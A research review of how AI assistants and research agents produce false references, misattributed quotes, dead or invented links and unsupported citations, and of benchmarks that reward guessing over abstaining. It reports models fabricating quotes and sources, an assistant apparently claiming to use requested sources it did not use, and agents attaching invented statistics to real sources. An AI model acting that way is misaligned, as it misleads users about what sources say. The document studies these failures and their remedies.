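Abstaining scores 0. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being right. If errors cost nothing, answering scores 0.1 on average, which beats abstaining. If an error costs three points, answering scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6, and the model should abstain. The break-even point is p = L / (1 + L), so with a three-point penalty it pays to answer only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for that threshold as 2, which is a slip.)

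Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, so models can keep guessing even if nobody wants them to.

An updated version appeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It cites the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

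The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four leading models, in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. We can calculate from the published scores that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would welcome that change, but GPT-5 would look worse on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

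The proposed solution is to state the penalty in the question. With a one-point penalty, this raised GPT-5's score without the double check from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that ordinary scoring penalizes caution, but not that such scoring made the models incautious. Testing that would require training two copies of a model under different grading rules and comparing them.

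Besides grading, the theory also covers pretraining. It predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that occur only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models should therefore do well on references, because authors publicise their work and a paper's title tends to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this puzzle and answer that the prediction is only a minimum, and that a neural network may store titles poorly compared with a database. That is reasonable, but it means the prediction about rare facts does not explain why models so often get references wrong. The prediction fits recent and obscure papers better than famous ones.

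### The "known entity" signal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers another explanation, based on experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. They also found a circuit that is active by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature, which suppresses this circuit, and Claude answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" leaves the circuit active, and Claude declines to answer.

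The researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and Claude replied, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the answer by changing the features directly. They report that these features can also activate by mistake without intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

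Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already manipulated a model's recognition signals in both directions, making it refuse questions about familiar entities and invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They found the signals in a model before chat training, and the same signals controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training had apparently repurposed an existing signal.

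This could produce a false reference if a researcher's name or a topic such as wind loads on bridges is familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model can recall few actual papers. But these experiments dealt with people, films and similar subjects, so applying their results to references is a guess.

Tests in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) suggest that the account holds for only some models. A panel of models answered questions about named entities, and refusals became rarer as recognition increased, as the account predicts. But some models never refused and always produced a confident biography.

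Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 784 factual questions. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions of that kind mention a year. On obscure facts from before that cutoff, it was wrong two thirds of the time and never declined. The refusals therefore depended on a cue in the question, not on whether the model had the answer.

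Kazei also changed the model's internal state just before it wrote its first word. Shifting the state in one direction made most wrong answers begin like refusals, although only about a third continued as actual refusals. Shifting it in the opposite direction turned most refusals into inventions and left correct answers intact. So Qwen, like Claude, has something like a switch between answering and declining that is separate from its knowledge, but its default seems to be the reverse of Claude's. Kazei found no distinct feature for making things up, which appears to be what Qwen does when nothing triggers a refusal.

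The difference most likely comes from training. A model that has only learned to continue text will do so even when it lacks an answer, so developers have to train it to decline. Anthropic trained Claude to do this, and apparently succeeded well enough that declining became the default. The two accounts of invented references are therefore compatible, because grading that rewards guesses gives developers less reason to train models to decline by default.

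### Asking again and comparing the answers

Asking a model whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for checking a catalogue. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Naser trained a program to tell real references from fabricated ones by their wording alone. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 88% of the time. The fabricated references listed fewer authors, and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones. But the labels came from the strict matching rule, which takes points off for missing authors, so the program may partly have learned to spot incomplete references.

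Repeating the question is more promising, because invented references tend to change from one attempt to the next. In Naser's experiment, 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of three attempts were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Titles were also more likely to be real if several models produced them: 95.6% of titles from three or more models were real, compared with 16.5% of those from only one.

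Semantic entropy, the measure in the 2024 *Nature* paper mentioned earlier, turns such agreement into a number. One asks the same question several times and puts answers with the same meaning into a cluster, so that "1 January" and "New Year's Day" count as one answer. If p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, then

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Suppose ten attempts all give the same answer. There is one cluster with p = 1, and since log 1 = 0, H is 0. If the answers split 5/3/2, then with natural logarithms

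H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

Entropy over ten attempts is highest when all ten answers differ, at log 10 = 2.30. A program can flag any answer whose entropy is above some threshold.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The answers form three clusters of one answer each, so H = log 3 ≈ 1.10, the highest possible value for three attempts.

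H depends only on the share of answers in each cluster, not on whether the answers are true. If the model had said 3 July ten times, H would have been 0, just as it would for ten correct answers. The SimpleQA experiment gives an idea of how often consistent answers are false. After the double check, GPT-5 still gave false answers to 14% of the questions, a quarter of those it answered, because it had judged its two answers consistent.

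Agreement between models has a similar weakness, because models can learn the same mistake from the same texts. It is even weaker evidence when the models are closely related. In Naser's experiment, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs did. The filter also discards real but obscure papers that a model mentions only once.

Models can repeat errors from published papers. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper, AugMix, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar recorded 220 citations to the incorrect version. A model trained on enough copies of the wrong title could give it every time.

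## News answers that credit the wrong outlet or speaker

An assistant that cites real articles from a web search can still credit a statement to the wrong article or speaker. In spring 2025 the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked ChatGPT about the Ukraine minerals deal, and ChatGPT quoted Volodymyr Zelensky as calling it "balanced and fair". The quote came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, and the article ChatGPT cited correctly named her as the speaker.

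LRT took part in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

### The same questions in 22 newsrooms

Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. A total of 271 journalists graded the 2,709 answers, with the assistants' names removed.

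The journalists graded accuracy (with a separate question on direct quotes), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, value judgements the assistant had added, and context. They rated each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotes | Quotes, where the answer had any |
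|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% |

Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors but by far the most sourcing problems, so an assistant can be relatively accurate and still handle sources badly. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with significant sourcing issues falls from 31% to 18%.

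The sourcing grade combines several failures: a link to a page that doesn't support the claim, no link at all, and phrases like "according to Radio France" with nothing to back them up. The last is the closest to misattribution, though some of those credits may have been correct but impossible to check. The journalists found such phrases in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. When Canada's CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none to CBC.

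The broadcasters had started their questions with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini only claimed to follow it. If they are right, Gemini probably does this less often when users make no such request. But the other three assistants received the same request and rarely responded that way.

News articles largely report what other people said, so an assistant can find the right article and still credit the wrong speaker. Gemini credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia, but VRT was quoting an economist. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, yet concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not. Assistants also omit the speaker. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) gave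 three AI tools a reporting task based on a set of documents and found that they turned attributed opinions into general statements.

### How far to trust the 45%

Thirty questions can't represent all news. The EBU and BBC took them from real audience searches and chose those that most of the broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. A different mix of questions could have raised or lowered the overall figure considerably. For example, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

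The results also varied widely between newsrooms. The share of answers with any significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant sourcing issue from 14% to 51%. Each newsroom graded about 120 answers per language. If the true rate of answers with any significant issue were 45% everywhere, chance would put most of the results between 36% and 54%, so something else must have contributed. The assistants may work better in some languages, or some journalists may have graded more strictly. The EBU and BBC briefed the graders with shared definitions and examples, and project teams checked every issue rated significant, but the study doesn't report how often graders agreed. Having several newsrooms grade the same translated answers would help separate strict grading from bad answers.

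The graders' employers also have a stake in the outcome, since the EBU negotiates with technology companies on its members' behalf. This is a reason to look beyond the percentages to the published examples, which are specific enough to be convincing.

The only comparison over time comes from the BBC, which ran a similar test in December 2024. The share of answers to its questions with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The improvement is more impressive because the first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones. But the second round's questions had to be settled further in advance, so they probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Gemini's sourcing hardly improved, and 47% of its answers to the BBC had significant sourcing issues.

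The EBU does not appear to have repeated the full study in 2026. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The products have changed faster than the research, and the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the study came out in October 2025.

### Naming the source of a real passage

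A news answer can get its facts wrong, its sources wrong or both, and graders have to separate the two kinds of error. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University avoided this problem by testing whether AI search tools could identify the source of a passage they were given. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) in March 2025, describes the test. The researchers took passages from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, then gave each passage to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

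Each passage was genuine, and the tool only had to identify its source. A wrong answer was therefore always an error about the source, whether or not the article itself was accurate. Such errors were avoidable, because the researchers used only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 passages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more queries than it answered.

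These error rates cover more than crediting the wrong outlet, because the researchers also graded the web address. In Grok 3's answers to its 200 queries, 154 citations led to error pages, in some cases even though Grok had identified the article correctly. Republished copies are also hard to classify. For three of the ten passages from the *Texas Tribune*, Perplexity Pro cited a copy on another site. A reader who follows that link will find the right text, but the *Tribune* may get neither credit for its reporting nor the visit.

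Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A tool can't be expected to identify an article it could not read, but it should report that it had no access.

At least in early 2025, paying for a chatbot did not protect users from false credits. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more passages correctly than their free counterparts, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often. Kalai and colleagues describe this trade-off between guessing and abstaining.

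The Tow Center ran each query only once and warned that a second run would probably give different answers. It also acknowledged that people don't normally use chatbots this way. OpenAI and Microsoft sent comments, but neither addressed the findings.

### Better answers, but uncertain credit

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Tow Center's test using newer products. A year after the test, CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) said the citation problem was not improving, but gave no new measurements. The other tests from 2026 mostly measure something else.

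Factual accuracy has improved. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each based on a BBC article from the same day. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and the older GPT-4o mini (69.0%). In a smaller test without answer options, the best systems scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower.

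More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant source. When it found the right one, it nearly always extracted the right answer. Questions in Hindi had the lowest accuracy, at 79%, and the chatbots answering them cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A correct choice counts towards the accuracy score whatever page the chatbot cites, so even 95% accuracy doesn't show how often the chatbot credited the right source.

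Two other tests, which seem to contradict each other, give no rate of misattribution. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a Forum AI study in which four chatbots' answers to questions about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Only about 36% of those answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved bias or the choice of sources.

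In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) first asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. Of the answers that showed some knowledge of the story, 92% named no source. Bridgman and Owen treat this as a failure to give credit, but a model answering from memory would often have had to guess the source, and leaving it out is better than guessing.

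Bridgman and Owen then turned web search on and asked about 140 articles. Of the answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The share that named one ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT, and rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude when the researchers asked for sources directly. They conclude that leaving out the name is a design choice.

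They are probably right, but these rates measure how often a model names a source, not how often it names the right one. In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini readily named the broadcaster it had been asked to use, often with no link to support the credit. It would be safer for the software to take the outlet's name from the page the model retrieved, so that the model could not credit CBC while linking to another outlet. The model could still pick the wrong page, or confuse the outlet with a person it quotes.

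### Invented quotes and experts

Text in quotation marks should be the speaker's exact words. In the EBU and BBC study, 12% of the answers with direct quotes had significant problems with those quotes. When asked about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity altered one quote from a union leader and gave two others, credited to the union and the city council, that the BBC could not find anywhere.

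Invented quotes also appear in published journalism, sometimes with an invented speaker. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five invented EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. After the EFF contacted the site, the site published a story quoting an invented EFF executive director, "Jared Cohen".

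This goes further than misattribution, because there was no real statement to misattribute. It is closer to a fabricated reference that names a real journal, with a real organisation in the journal's place. The usual check also works, since the EFF can confirm who is on its staff.

Nobody has established that AI wrote the quotes. The site did not answer the EFF's enquiries, and the EFF objected to the false quotes "whether or not they're using AI". The EFF places the site among outlets that are "hallucinating or fabricating" its staff. A language model could easily have produced the quotes, but a person could also have invented the experts, and the articles alone don't show which happened.

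In other cases, the publication or the writer has confirmed that AI was involved. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article for attributing AI-generated quotations to someone who never said them. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) calls this a serious failure and says it broke the site's policy on AI.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, admitted to a similar failure the following month. A freelance journalist had found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotes in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter. Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and presented as quotes what should have been paraphrases. His explanation establishes that he used AI, but not whether he or the tool added the quotation marks. It also doesn't account for a post that quoted eight people from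 a CJR project. According to CJR, none of them had appeared in the project, so the quotes could not have been paraphrases of what they said there.

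## Research agents whose citations are dead or do not support the text

A research agent searches the web in many steps and then writes a long report. Google and OpenAI both offer such an agent under the name "deep research". A news assistant usually adds a few links to a short answer, but these reports may contain more than a hundred. Few people will open that many, so it matters how often the links lead to a real page and how often that page supports the text.

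### Dead links and invented links

A dead link may be invented, or it may point to a page that once existed, because web pages disappear and search engines can go on listing them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to tell the two apart. The researchers' program requests each cited address and, if it gets an error or no response, looks for the address in the archive. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If the archive has no copy, the researchers count the address as invented.

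The researchers applied this test to ten systems' answers to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. They report a total of 53,090 links, but only 23,269 came from these ten systems. The rest probably came from other systems in the same collection, which the researchers left out of their analysis.

| System | Links | Not working | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
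| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

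Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. The gap comes from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the research agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than the 4.8% average. Gemini's agent also wrote the most links, 113 per question, and its reports earned a top score for quality on the same benchmark, which does not test whether links work.

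A research agent can invent addresses even when its search tool gives it real ones to copy. Rao and colleagues suspect that Gemini's agent blends the addresses of several retrieved pages, and that OpenAI's agent may be limited to links it has visited, but they could not inspect either system. The four GPT models in the table had about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of the pages, which suggests that these models wrote some addresses from memory.

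The researchers call their figures lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive they relied on is incomplete, and a real page that vanished before anyone saved it counts as invented. Other errors lower the figures. Many publishers' sites refuse automated requests, and the program does not count a refusal as a dead link. When the researchers opened 600 unclear links in a real browser, they classed 89% as live or blocked. But a blocking page shows only that the site is running, and an invented address on the same site might also be blocked. The range of 3 to 13% is best treated as a rough estimate.

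A second test covered 168,021 links from three models, which answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the links did not work. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude's links were dead. However, the researchers took the links from the source lists that the companies' software returns with each answer, not from the answers themselves. The dead links may therefore be due more to an outdated search index than to anything the models wrote.

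### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a program called urlhealth, which a model can run on its own links while it writes. It classifies each link as live, dead but archived, probably invented, or unclear. Three models had access to urlhealth while answering 435 of the expert questions, and could replace bad links over several rounds. The share of links that were dead or invented fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

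These figures leave out the unclear links, which made up 10–20% of the total. If 11% of those were dead, as in the browser check, each final figure would rise by one or two percentage points. The improvement would still be large for GPT-5.1 but more modest for Claude.

A model also has to act on the results of its link checks. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, ran the checks and then proposed the same bad links again. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of its links were still not live.

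By the summer of 2026, the best agents seemed to need less help citing real papers. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven research agents for papers on how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Each agent made five attempts, and the researchers looked up every reference by hand. They found no invented references from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral 3.5 or Edison, a specialised literature-search agent. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 references, and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69.

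The task covered a single narrow topic and asked for papers from before 2005, which models tend to know better than recent ones. Even the best agent, Opus 4.8, found on average only 54% of the 19 papers that an expert review had used.

Real references can still contain errors. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested reviews by Claude, NotebookLM and Codex and reports that every article they named exists. But two of the search reports gave real articles the wrong titles, and one quotation credited to an article came from a referee's comment on it. A link checker would pass that quotation's citation. It would also pass any working page that a model substituted for a dead one, even if the page had nothing to do with the claim.

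### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually measure support with two numbers:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that help support their claim / all citations

Here is an imaginary four-sentence report in which every sentence needs a citation.

| Sentence | Cited sources | What the sources contain | Fully supported? |
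|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The school moved its start from 8:00 to 8:45. | A | A reports the change. | Yes |
| 2. Pupils then slept half an hour longer, and absences fell by a tenth. | A, B | A gives the sleep figure. B is about homework. | No |
| 3. Bus costs rose by 4%. | None | | No |
| 4. Most parents supported the change. | C, D | C is a survey of the parents with this result. D is about teachers' pay. | Yes |

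Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. The report contains five citations, counting A twice. Both citations of A and the citation of C help support their sentences, so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The citation of A in sentence 2 counts towards precision even though that sentence is not fully supported.

An agent could raise its recall to 100% by deleting sentences 2 and 3, but the reader would then lose the correct figure for sleep. A report can therefore score high while leaving out a great deal.

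Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured something close to precision for 14 models on 130 research questions. Their program opens each link, and a model judge assesses whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the sentence. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 94% and 100% of the links worked, and between 81% and 96% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. But the share that supported the text ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers call this last score factual accuracy, although the judge checked each sentence only against the cited page.

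The scores are probably somewhat too low. When a passage has a citation only at the end, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. In the school report, it would apply sentence 4's citations to sentence 3, which would then fail even though the agent cited nothing for the cost of buses.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times an agent could use its tools, such as web search, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the text fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages stayed on topic throughout. The researchers blame information overload, which is plausible, but longer reports may also contain more uncited sentences for the program to attach to the next citation.

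Another possibility is that an agent with many sources reads less of each. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, gave a model small enough for a laptop either 400 or 1,500 characters of each paper it retrieved. With the longer extracts, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. When the model received the papers that human experts had cited on the topic, the share rose from 37% to the same 58%. So this model benefited from seeing more of each source, even if it was not the best source. Larger models may behave differently. (Chaganti also reports a "citation recall", but uses the term for the share of the relevant papers that the model cited.)

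### Tracing an unsupported sentence to one agent

In a typical research agent, several smaller agents pass text to each other. A searcher extracts or summarises web pages. A researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator, the coordinating agent, assembles the notes into the final report. A claim can lose its citation or gain a false detail at any of these steps.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find the step. They start with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but lacks support from the sources it cites. A model judge, GPT-5 mini, then compares the sentence with everything that the agent who wrote it had received:

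1. The judge collects all the input passages that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. The judge removes the passages that came without citations. If the rest are not enough, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. If the sentence has no citation of its own, the error is a missing citation.
4. The judge keeps only those passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these do not fully support it, the sentence has insufficient citations.

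If the sentence passes all four tests, the agent accurately relayed what it had received. The procedure then repeats the tests on the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and keeps moving back this way until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

An orchestrator can drop or replace the citations in a researcher's notes. In one case, a note on Warren Buffett's plan to keep most of Berkshire Hathaway's major holdings cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the orchestrator paraphrased the note without citing the letter. In another, the orchestrator took figures on how long central banks hold certain reserves from a note that cited one World Bank document, then cited a different one that did not sufficiently support them.

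The judge labels anything that the agent's input does not support a "hallucination", even if it is true. For example, it flagged two details in a sentence about Japanese consumers, although the cited article did discuss some of those points. The article may have been in the model's training data.

Tracing a claim to its origin matters most when one agent invents it early and later agents attach plausible citations to it. In one run, a searcher summarised articles about a new United States Space Force office and added a claim, found in none of them, that the office's tracking data would go into shared databases. The researcher copied the claim into its notes with links to two of the articles, and the orchestrator repeated it with three links. The orchestrator had reported its input correctly, so finding the source of the error requires tracing the claim back to the searcher.

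### Where the errors arise

Hirsch and colleagues tested Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source research agents in May 2026. They first sampled between 110 and 200 outputs per agent, using 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench, and counted how many contained an error.

| Agent and task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
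| Searcher: summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher: summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter: draft chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator: final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made few errors, while AI-Q's searcher, which summarised the top three search results together, made an error in 62% of its sentences. Combining pages is plausibly harder because a model has to keep track of which fact came from which page, a difficulty that also arises within one long input. But AI-Q's summaries came from a commercial search service and MS-Agent's from GPT-5 nano, so the models differed as well as the tasks. Nobody had one model summarise the same pages both separately and together.

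The choice of model probably also explains why hallucinations made up a smaller share of errors at the end of the chain. They accounted for 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher, which ran on a small open model, but only 31% of those by its orchestrator, which ran on GPT-5.2. TrajectoryKit used the same small model for every role, and hallucinations were the main error in each.

The researchers then traced the errors in the final reports. AI-Q had a citation recall of 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the final errors arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of all the final errors were hallucinations, and the share was nearly the same for errors that arose at the orchestrator. Most of the orchestrator's other errors involved citations, and missing citations alone accounted for 48%.

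Tracing attributes most of the final errors to AI-Q's orchestrator, even though the researcher made errors more than twice as often. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing begins at the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the tracing counts only the orchestrator's error. The 84.7% therefore shows where the last error occurred, and some of those sentences would still lack support if the orchestrator had handled them perfectly.

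In MS-Agent, almost all of the orchestrator's errors involved citations. Its agents refer to each other's notes by internal codes, and some of these ended up in the final report, where they mean nothing to a reader. This looks like a fault in the harness, since each note lists its sources and a program could replace each code with the links from its note.

Worse, TrajectoryKit's orchestrator tended to attach precise, invented statistics to real sources. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its final reports. Yet its reports scored about as well for quality as MS-Agent's, so this benchmark's quality score evidently doesn't reflect unsupported claims or dead links.

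### How reliable is the model judge?

All these percentages depend on GPT-5 mini's judgments. To check them, Hirsch and colleagues gave 50 sentences from AI-Q to graduate students, who chose between six labels: the four errors, "no citation needed" and "no issues". Two students labelled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. GPT-5 mini's label matched the students' label in 76% of cases.

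The task is hard for people too. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 between the students and 0.62 between the judge and the students' final labels. A match required the exact type of error, so the 76% figure may understate how well the judge tells good sentences from bad ones.

Still, 76% agreement on 50 sentences means 12 disagreements, and in so small a sample the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from about 64% to 88%. This is enough to conclude that AI-Q's researcher makes more errors than its orchestrator (70.8% against 30.9%), but not to treat 31% as a precise share of hallucinations. An error several steps back is also harder to locate, because the judge has to be right at each step. The students labelled only AI-Q sentences, so no human checked the extreme figures for TrajectoryKit.

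More recent judges still make mistakes by being too lenient or too strict. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the claim being checked is that a dataset has 300 more annotations than an earlier one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the real difference, 278, but accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation". In another example, GPT-6.1 Sol found only partial evidence for a citation that human annotators had marked as correct.

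Evidence on the newest agents is limited. The tests from the second half of 2026 mainly check whether references exist, and nobody seems to have published citation recall for the agents that companies were selling that autumn. The nearest evidence comes from Romanov and colleagues, who also gave seven models the papers on calcium binding and asked for the measurements in them. The models reported the two binding values correctly at least 99% of the time, but identified the protein preparation that the values belonged to only 81% of the time. A report built on such results could cite the right paper and copy the number correctly, but attribute it to the wrong experiment.

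### Keeping the source attached to the claim

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple changes to AI-Q. The first replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited, because those extracts had contained few errors. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without a citation. They tested each change separately on 50 questions.

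| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without lowering the quality score. But the standard errors of the recall figures are between three and four points, so the gains could be partly or wholly due to chance. The original version's recall also differed by almost six points between these 50 questions and the earlier 20, which is more than either change achieved. The results are encouraging, and the instruction is easy to add, but the test needs repeating with more questions.

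After the added instruction, missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. The researcher's share of the final errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. One would expect this rise if the orchestrator's errors had been hiding some of the researcher's.

A more thorough solution is to send the source along with each claim. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed short claims through a chain of five agents, all running on small open models. When each agent received only the previous agent's text, 63% of the claims kept their original meaning if all five agents ran on the same model, and 31% did if each ran on a different one. When every agent instead received a structured record with the claim, its source, the evidence and whether the evidence supported it, 97% of the claims kept their meaning in the single-model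 chain.

Part of this improvement may have come from the format. The first version asked for a summary, which invites rewording, while the record has a field for the claim, which an agent can copy. A research agent can't copy everything, because it has to combine many claims into readable prose.

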